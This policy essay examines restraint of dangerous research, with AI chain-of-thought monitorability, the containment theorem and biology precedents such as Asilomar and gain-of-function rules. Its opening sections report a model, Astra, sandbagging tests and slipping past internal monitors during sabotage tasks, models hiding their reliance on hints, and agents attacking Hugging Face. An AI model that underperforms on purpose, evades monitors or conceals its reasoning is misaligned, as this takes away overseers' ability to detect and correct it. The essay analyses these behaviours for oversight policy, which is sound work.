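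Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. The text may drift away from ordinary English if training rewards only correct answers, and penalising suspicious text may teach a model to hide its intentions while keeping them. A new architecture (a different arrangement of the model's parts) might also let a model reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with such an architecture and document the decision if they release the model.

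The looped transformer is an architecture of this kind. It sends information through the same layers several times before it writes anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to build them.

People can partly judge an architecture before anyone trains a model with it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides a way to calculate an upper limit on how many steps in a row a model can compute without producing readable text. In a looped model, this limit grows with the number of loops. One small looped model has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, which gives 192 layers of computation for each piece of text it writes, and eight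 loops would give 384. The calculation measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, which may be far more than it actually does.

In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its model GPT-6 Astra. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

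OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on 3 September that Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

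OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of this improvement might only mean that Astra revealed less.

Other companies have seen similar changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found its model Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier ones, although people could still read its reasoning. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job companies now give it.

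Anyone who wants to restrict this research needs to know what is causing the decline. If looping is the cause, a ban on looped models would help. But models may be writing less only because they are more capable, in which case the ban would stop useful work without solving the problem.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping on small, openly available models. In five of their eight tasks, they gave a model a question with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and told it not to reveal that it was relying on the guess. Another model then read its reasoning to see whether it did.

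Their score allows for the possibility that a model finds the answer by itself. Suppose it gets 60% of its attempts right without the guess and 80% with it. At least a quarter of its correct answers with the guess are then due to the guess. If the monitor detects the model relying on the guess in only 15% of those correct answers, the score is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%.

For one model, doubling the loops from four to eight cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score also fell on engineering questions but changed little on the other five tasks. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. Looping can therefore make reasoning less visible in some circumstances, but banning every looped model would be a crude remedy.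 The models were far smaller than Astra, so the results may not apply to it.

A rule could instead require a minimum level of visibility, whatever the architecture. Davies and Bearman want companies to report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
- how easily people can read the reasoning
- how well it reflects the computation that the model performed
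- how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss
- how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions

Between them, the three leading companies have reported on all five of these, but no single company has. Reporting alone may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway.

### Systems that might suffer

A research project could also harm the system it creates. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness (which he calls "synthetic phenomenology") or knowingly risks doing so. He had already proposed a moratorium in *Should we fear* (2018).

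Metzinger starts from the principle that nobody should risk increasing suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might suffer, and there might eventually be far more of them than people. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or of what suffering would be in a machine. He considers it unethical to run such a large risk blindly. He also fears that companies might find suffering useful if machines learned faster when they wanted to escape an unpleasant state.

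He wants research on suffering to continue during the ban. Its results could end the ban before 2050, extend it, or replace it with narrower rules. As a starting point, he lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering system must meet. Two of them are that the system has conscious experience and that it has a conscious model of itself, because it has to experience the pain as its own. If engineers could reliably block any one of the four, they could prevent suffering by design.

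Metzinger accepts that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to create it. He also credits Magnus Vinding with the warning that malicious people could use a better understanding of suffering to cause more of it. Banning this research would leave people ignorant of the risk, but exempting it from a ban might permit the most dangerous experiments.

Artificial suffering is much harder to recognise in advance than self-replication. Whether a researcher "knowingly" risks creating consciousness depends on what the researcher believes. Someone who thinks computers can never be conscious could train any system without breaking the rule, while someone who thinks today's language models might be conscious would have to stop. Asking the system would not settle the matter, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any.

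*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as he formulated it, because it rests on a category error. A category error treats one kind of thing as if it were another, as in asking what a number weighs. If no machine could be conscious, there would be nothing to ban. But Metzinger claims only that machine consciousness is possible, so a critic who only doubts it has not refuted him.

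An open review of that reply, *Review of: "Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology"* (2024), objects that Metzinger's argument would also require a massive decrease in the human population. Every human life includes some suffering, so a rule against adding more seems to count against having children. Metzinger could answer that people have very good reasons to have children and know roughly what a human life is like. But AI developers also claim to have good reasons, such as curing diseases, so he would need to explain why theirs are not good enough.

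### What the containment theorem proves

Some people argue that a mathematical proof already settles whether anyone could manage a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

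The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists, which works for every program.
2. Take any program T that runs in isolation and cannot harm anyone. Write a new program that runs T and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs for ever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
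5. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and conclude that nobody could guarantee its containment.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid, but it does not show that every powerful system is unmanageable. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can predict every program, but a program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its designers specified.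 Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining powerful AI, accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

A checker can also be useful without being perfect. It could approve a program only if it found a proof of safety. For example, it might approve only programs that stop after a million steps and have no connection to the outside world. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would not have to solve the halting problem. The theorem rules out a checker that sorts every program correctly, but a regulator doesn't need such a checker if they are willing to refuse some safe projects.

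The month-long agent is a harder case than a fixed program because it can write and run new programs. No checker could correctly sort everything it might write. But its designers could make it run all its programs in a sealed environment with a time limit, and then try to prove that nothing can get out.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can predict what some programs will do, but say that formal proofs have worked only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a machine able to tackle epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answers that designers could stop an AI system from running arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. The theorem does not settle this disagreement, which is about how much a system could do within strict limits. Supporters and critics of Scientist AI disagree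 about the same thing.

Confidence can also come from experience rather than proof. An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), points out that people run billions of programs without proof that none of them could start a nuclear war, and that long experience gives them practical confidence. Nobody has such experience with a superintelligence, and CSER accepts that a complex system can surprise its designers even if its behaviour is predictable in principle. Both points are better reasons for caution than the theorem, which applies to a collection of simple programs as much as to advanced AI.

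### Applying the questions

The table applies the six questions to recursive self-improvement (RSI), to models that reason without readable text, and to assistants that do short tasks such as booking a flight or correcting a spreadsheet. The answers are judgements.

| Question | RSI | Unreadable reasoning | Short-task assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people test it safely? | Single steps, yes; the full loop, doubtful | Yes with small models; doubtful with the most capable | Mostly yes |
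| Can people recall the results? | No, once others learn the methods | The model, if nobody has copied it; the design, no | Usually, by switching off the service |
| Can people inspect it? | Less and less if AI works faster than reviewers | Its actions, but little of its reasoning | Its actions, and sometimes its reasoning |
| Does danger arise during the research? | Yes | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Rarely |
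| Is there a safer route? | Perhaps, with people directing the research | Yes, readable reasoning at a higher cost | These assistants are often the safer route |
| Could the system be harmed? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

RSI has the worst answers, but reasonable judges could still disagree about most of them. One judge might agree with Amodei that a review between generations is an adequate test, while another might agree with Cohen that a capable enough model would recognise that it was being tested. METR's evidence from Anthropic cannot settle this, because it mainly concerns people working with AI assistance, so a judge has to guess what would happen without the people. Judges might also disagree about whether assisted research is a safer route or an early stage of the same danger.

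The main disagreement about unreadable reasoning is how much more harmful behaviour people would miss if they could see only a model's actions. If monitors caught 80% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 85% with the reasoning, someone might accept the loss in return for cheaper models. If monitors caught only 40% from actions alone, the same person would probably want to keep the reasoning readable. Davies and Bearman ask companies to report this difference, which could narrow the disagreement.

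Short-task assistants look manageable, partly because a person can check the result before much depends on it. But an easy task may not require any written reasoning, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that an assistant is safe. Someone could also link 1,000 short tasks into something close to the month-long agent. A judge who considers only the individual tasks would approve the assistant, while one who considers how people might combine them would want to limit how long it can run unsupervised.

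The last row does not help to choose between the three. A judge who thinks an unknown risk of suffering is enough for a ban would have to consider banning all three, including the travel assistant. Other judges would ignore the row until someone had a usable theory of consciousness.

Even good judges would raise many false alarms if unmanageable research is rare. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that ten of 1,000 research avenues are unmanageable, and that a panel correctly identifies 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag nine unmanageable avenues and 99 manageable ones, so only about one in 12 of its warnings would be right. Requiring a second, independent panel to agree would cut the false alarms to about ten. But the two panels together would miss about two unmanageable avenues instead of one, which might be worse overall if a single miss could cause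 irreversible harm. A flag is therefore a better reason to pause the research for closer study than to ban it permanently straight away.

### A false alarm and a missed warning

AI developers have both overestimated and underestimated the dangers of their research. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading or abusive text on a large scale. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had reason to worry, since nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded, but it overestimated the harm GPT-2 would do. The mistake did little harm because OpenAI had delayed the release by nine months and had not given up the research.

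OpenAI missed a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A year earlier, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had recommended investing in programs that monitor models' reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents' activity if it had been running at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

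## How restraint has worked in other sciences, and what it cost

Recognising dangerous research does little good unless people hold back from it. Most of the evidence on whether they can do so comes from biology, where scientists and governments have tried a voluntary pause, a treaty, an informal norm, a funding cut, and a warning issued years before anyone could do the research it warned against.

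### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first meeting on such hazards, held in 1973, to her plan. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer on a cloning experiment that made the method look much more useful and the safety question more urgent.

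*A Controversy On Tape* recounts how biologists at a conference later that year decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories appear to have complied.

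The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded containment, in which the precautions increase with the estimated danger. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape the rules on both sides of the Atlantic.

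NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Tests of the danger helped to justify this. In one, researchers in a maximum-containment laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria and found them far less infectious than the virus. Restraint could end quickly because researchers could study the feared accident safely. If Michael Cohen is right that a capable agent can recognise a test, safe tests could not justify ending a pause on research into long-term planners in the same way.

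The pause delayed a small group of researchers by a few months, but the containment rules set some teams back more. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a military research site in England, because it needed a maximum-containment laboratory to clone the human insulin gene. Because of contamination, the team cloned the rat gene instead. The company Genentech won the race by using chemically synthesised DNA, which the rules treated more leniently.

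The rules may, on balance, have helped industry as a whole. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, studied local regulation around Boston and concluded that it enabled the biotechnology industry there rather than hindering research. A likely reason is that a company with a clear local rule could build a laboratory without fearing that the city would close it.

The scientists also had selfish reasons for restraint. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". A voluntary pause let them write most of the rules themselves. People often suspect AI companies of wanting the same thing when they propose their own standards.

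### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised the meeting, whereas governments made the treaty. The convention, which has no inspectors, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

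The Soviet Union helped to create the convention and violated it from the beginning. *Advances in Development of Countermeasures for Potential Biothreat Agents* (Pittman, McKee and Dembek, 2012) describes the Soviet programme as large-scale. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

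Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected a draft agreement to do so in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and might expose commercial secrets.

This case supports Max More's warning that careful parties stop while others carry on. It also supports Joy's view that the United States was right to stop alone. The country gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and could continue defensive research. A country that stopped developing AI might have no such substitute, and a rival with a secret programme could use its AI to extend its lead.

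The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years despite its size. An AI treaty without inspections would also rely on members' honesty, although a very large data centre is harder to disguise than a drug factory.

### Editing human embryos

CRISPR–Cas9, which biologists developed in 2012, made it much easier to change a chosen gene. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In 2015 a group of scientists called for a halt to producing children this way, and *Trust in Science* notes that some of them had also led the call for restraint in the 1970s. An international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad agreement in society. It did not oppose laboratory research on embryos that would not be implanted.

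The norm held for about three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection more simply by washing the sperm. Several foreign scientists had heard about the project, but none had made it public.

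Scientists around the world condemned He. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By then, a third child had been born. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Some scientists called for a fixed-term worldwide moratorium, while the World Health Organization developed standards for national regulators, which it published in 2021.

He Jiankui's experiment did not start a race to create gene-edited babies, partly because there was little to gain. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose one without it, so they lose nothing under the norm against heritable editing. The norm mainly hurts the few couples for whom screening cannot work.

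He Jiankui broke the norm against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, exposing three children to unknown risks. This was a serious wrong, but the damage stopped there and the norm recovered. A norm against building agents that copy themselves would have to work much better, because a single violation might release an agent that nobody could recall.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

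Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the term became common in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets.

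In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them, including work it considered urgent for public health. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for experiments that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through that review in its first few years, which could mean that such experiments were rare or that officials defined them too narrowly.

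A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that officials had 120 days to produce the replacement. They missed the deadline. According to Reason (2025), Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay.

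The new policy, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It ends federal funding for any experiment that could cause serious harm to society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct one. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it would rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

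The system works as follows:

1. Researchers state in writing whether their project is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither.
2. An independent body reviews the potentially dangerous projects, normally within 90 days. It can recommend funding only if the plan has been changed, where necessary, so that no forbidden experiment takes place.
3. If a project unexpectedly turns dangerous, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.
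4. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

The review body can also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is harmless. Someone who made one false statement would have at most a 25% chance of an audit, while a laboratory that made four would have up to a 68% chance of at least one audit.

The policy has large gaps. It does not ban privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says such research is generally outside federal policy unless it uses certain listed pathogens. The policy also allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved.

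Many microbiologists think the policy stops too much research. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), experts also said that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Nobody can measure that loss directly, because nobody knows which of the cancelled experiments would have led to a vaccine. The policy's benefit is just as hard to measure, because nobody can count the leaks it prevented.

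The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. By then, the United States had spent 15 years arguing about which experiments to forbid and had replaced its definition of them several times.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, as gloves do. DNA is right-handed, and proteins are made of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make mirror images of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it either, and then it could spread through the environment unchecked.

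On 12 December 2024 an international group of scientists published a 299-page report on this danger. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had earlier worked towards mirror cells themselves. The group asked scientists to pause the work and funders not to support it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025). A presentation to the US National Academies says they thought medicines and vaccines against mirror bacteria would be feasible but probably not enough to prevent widespread harm, and that mirror life had limited benefits. They thought work on single mirror molecules could continue, because these cannot reproduce and might make long-lasting drugs.

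The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders then ruled out paying for mirror life, while the British funding agency UKRI only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In July 2026 the US government included mirror organisms in a footnote to its funding ban. This federal rule came 19 months after the scientific warning, compared with the 15 years of argument over pathogens.

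Scientists still disagree about how close research should come to making a mirror bacterium. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins, could make useful drugs cheaply but would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a *Nature* commentary on whether to stop research in the field, written by Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules. Some people reject the premise of a ban. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop where more than 125 participants discussed how governance could develop alongside the science, "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur".

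The pause appears to be holding. BBC Science Focus reports no known attempts to make mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded related projects, some as late as 2019. But experts put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, so researchers have given up very little by pausing. A better test will come when a laboratory could create a mirror organism within a year or two. Some experts warned at the end of 2025 that other research might accidentally bring that moment closer.

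### What the rules on dangerous pathogens cost

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law stopped him from having them, and prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the rules that followed. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any germ or toxin on an official list of "select agents". After anthrax spores sent by post killed five people in 2001, the government extended the rules to anyone who possessed a listed agent, and added background checks and inspections.

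In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted the scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of US funding, before and after 2002. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the list. The last column of the table shows the increase in the cost of one paper, calculated from their figures as Morse gives them.

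| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, which suggests that research was becoming more expensive for reasons unrelated to the rules. If the same trend affected anthrax and Ebola research, it would leave a further increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. However, Discover reported that the *Klebsiella* figures did not change, in which case the trend would explain none of the increase for either.

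Even the smaller figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Funding rose sharply after 2001, and Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal work in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The number of papers is a crude measure of output, since one successful vaccine trial may be worth more than ten minor studies.

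Several of the feared effects did not occur. The total number of papers on both organisms rose. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that scientists did not leave the field in large numbers and that no small group of powerful institutions came to control it. But many newcomers soon left, and international collaboration on anthrax declined.

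Other evidence suggests that some institutions found the rules too expensive. In *Twenty Years After the Patriot Act, What Is the Future of Biosecurity?* (2021), the magazine Issues in Science and Technology reports that grants did not cover the cost of guards, locks and administrators, and that only 323 of the 817 facilities officials expected to register had done so by 2004. In surveys that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security. Yet in a later survey 93% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, so the people who bore the cost mostly objected to how the rules worked, not to having them.

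The benefits of this spending are much less clear. Laboratories sent officials 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. But there are no comparable records from before the rules, so thefts may have been just as rare then. The 2001 spores presumably came from a federal laboratory, where an insider would have had authorised access. People with some training can also collect many of the listed germs from nature. Germany faced only anthrax hoaxes in 2001 and kept its existing safety laws, the oldest of which dated from 1900.

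Part of the cost was avoidable, because the rules at first treated every listed agent alike. A laboratory working with a fairly weak toxin needed the same security as one working with Ebola. After a presidential order in 2010, officials picked out 13 agents for the strictest controls. This experience supports using tiers in AI oversight. By comparison, OpenAI's monitoring takes an extra 20% in computing power, far below a doubling of the cost of research, though the 20% leaves out staff time and delays.

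### How AI compares

The table compares the five cases with recursive self-improvement (RSI). The entries are judgements of the situation when people were deciding whether to hold back.

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility | Commercial value | Clarity of the forbidden act | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | High, through grants and papers | Small, but soon large | High | Weakened bacteria |
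| Biological weapons | Many governments | Low | Almost none | Low, since it depends on purpose | Other weapons |
| Embryo editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until a birth | Modest | High | Embryo screening |
| Pathogen enhancement | Specialised laboratories | High with public money, low otherwise | Small | Disputed | Partial, such as work on weakened strains |
| Mirror life | None yet | Fairly high | Very small | High for the organism, low for earlier steps | Single mirror molecules |
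| RSI | A few leading companies | Low for methods, higher for data centres | Very large | Low | Unproven |

AI's main advantage for restraint appears to be that few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper. Having few capable actors also doesn't guarantee restraint, since a single government defeated the purpose of the weapons convention.

Violations of research limits would be harder to detect in AI than in the recombinant DNA research of 1974. Biologists then published their methods and depended on a few public funders, so colleagues would probably have noticed a violation. AI companies keep their best methods secret and fund their own work. METR needed staff inside Anthropic to find out how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

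The largest difference is commercial. Genentech did not exist when Berg's group published its letter. The scientists in the five cases never gave up work that the world's most valuable companies used to make their main products, but AI companies would have to give up such work to stop all AI-assisted research. They would lose much less from a ban on full RSI today, because they can't yet do it. That is one reason to agree on a limit early.

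A rule is easier to follow when everyone can tell whether someone has broken it. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is a single, definite act, but a company hands its research to AI one task at a time. Recursive self-improvement is more like pathogen enhancement, because ordinary work in both fields can drift into forbidden work without anyone intending it. Biologists must stop work and report a surprising result within 24 hours, and a similar rule could be useful in AI.

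Biologists found restraint bearable because they had good substitutes. Scientist AI might substitute for agents, and research directed by people might substitute for RSI, but nobody has yet shown that either can deliver most of the benefits.

Mirror life is a weak precedent for AI, because nobody can make it yet and hardly anyone would profit from it. The weapons convention is also a poor match, since armies doubted the usefulness of germs that could infect their own soldiers, while governments expect AI to be very useful. Asilomar is a better guide to how scientists can organise a short pause than to whether competing companies would keep a long one. Pathogen enhancement is the closest match of the five, but the US government restrained it mainly by withholding grants, which would have little effect on a company with its own money.

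Most biological rules also control physical things. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* explains that before 2001, Western proposals focused on access to pathogens and included little about controlling knowledge. The cases are therefore more encouraging for limits on large computers than for the restrictions on ideas that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Lists of successful restraint

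In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas looks beyond biology and argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of technologies that many had thought inevitable. He lists about 160 candidates but says many need much more analysis.

A list of technologies that people have held back can refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but it cannot show how often restraint works. A list of 160 successes would look the same whether people had seriously tried to hold back 200 technologies, a success rate of 80%, or 4,000, a rate of 4%.

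Some entries may not be examples of restraint. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, for example, but poor batteries are enough to explain that. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* excludes such cases by including only those where someone could have expected substantial gains and gave them up out of concern for harm to others. By that standard, mirror life hardly counts, and biological weapons count only if they would have been worth having.

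The project's filter still leaves out the failures, which readers need to learn what makes restraint work. For example, even if every success on a list involved public fear, that would mean little if most of the failures did too. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

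An early attempt at restraint in nuclear physics failed. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, who had realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, asked other physicists not to publish their results on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Only a few laboratories could do the work and the request was clear, but the scientists were competing for credit and war was approaching.

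The evidence can also make restraint look less successful than it was. People remember the gene-edited babies born in 2018 because someone broke the norm, but they rarely hear of a scientist who considered a dangerous experiment and dropped it. Secret programmes have the opposite effect until they are discovered, because they look like compliance. A list of successes made in 1985 could have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating at the time.

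## Whether a ban on AI research could be checked

The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors. A government that gave up AI research would therefore want evidence that its rivals had given it up too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft agreement he helped to write, Scher (2025) called checking the research ban one of the "weak points in our current plan".

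### Why limits on chips would not be enough

Governments can find large data centres fairly easily because they use so much electricity. One H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, draws about as much as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. But a model's abilities also depend on its training data and on algorithms, the methods that turn data and computing power into a working model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on computing power for training, even one below the level companies commonly use, would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

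Limiting chips might do little to slow the search for better algorithms, because many past innovations needed few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations that contributed to the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original publications to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, which use as much electricity as eight homes. The inventors of the transformer used eight older chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

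Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. They may also overstate what researchers need, since people with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The hardware used to develop innovations has roughly doubled in power each year. If that continued, developing a typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s.

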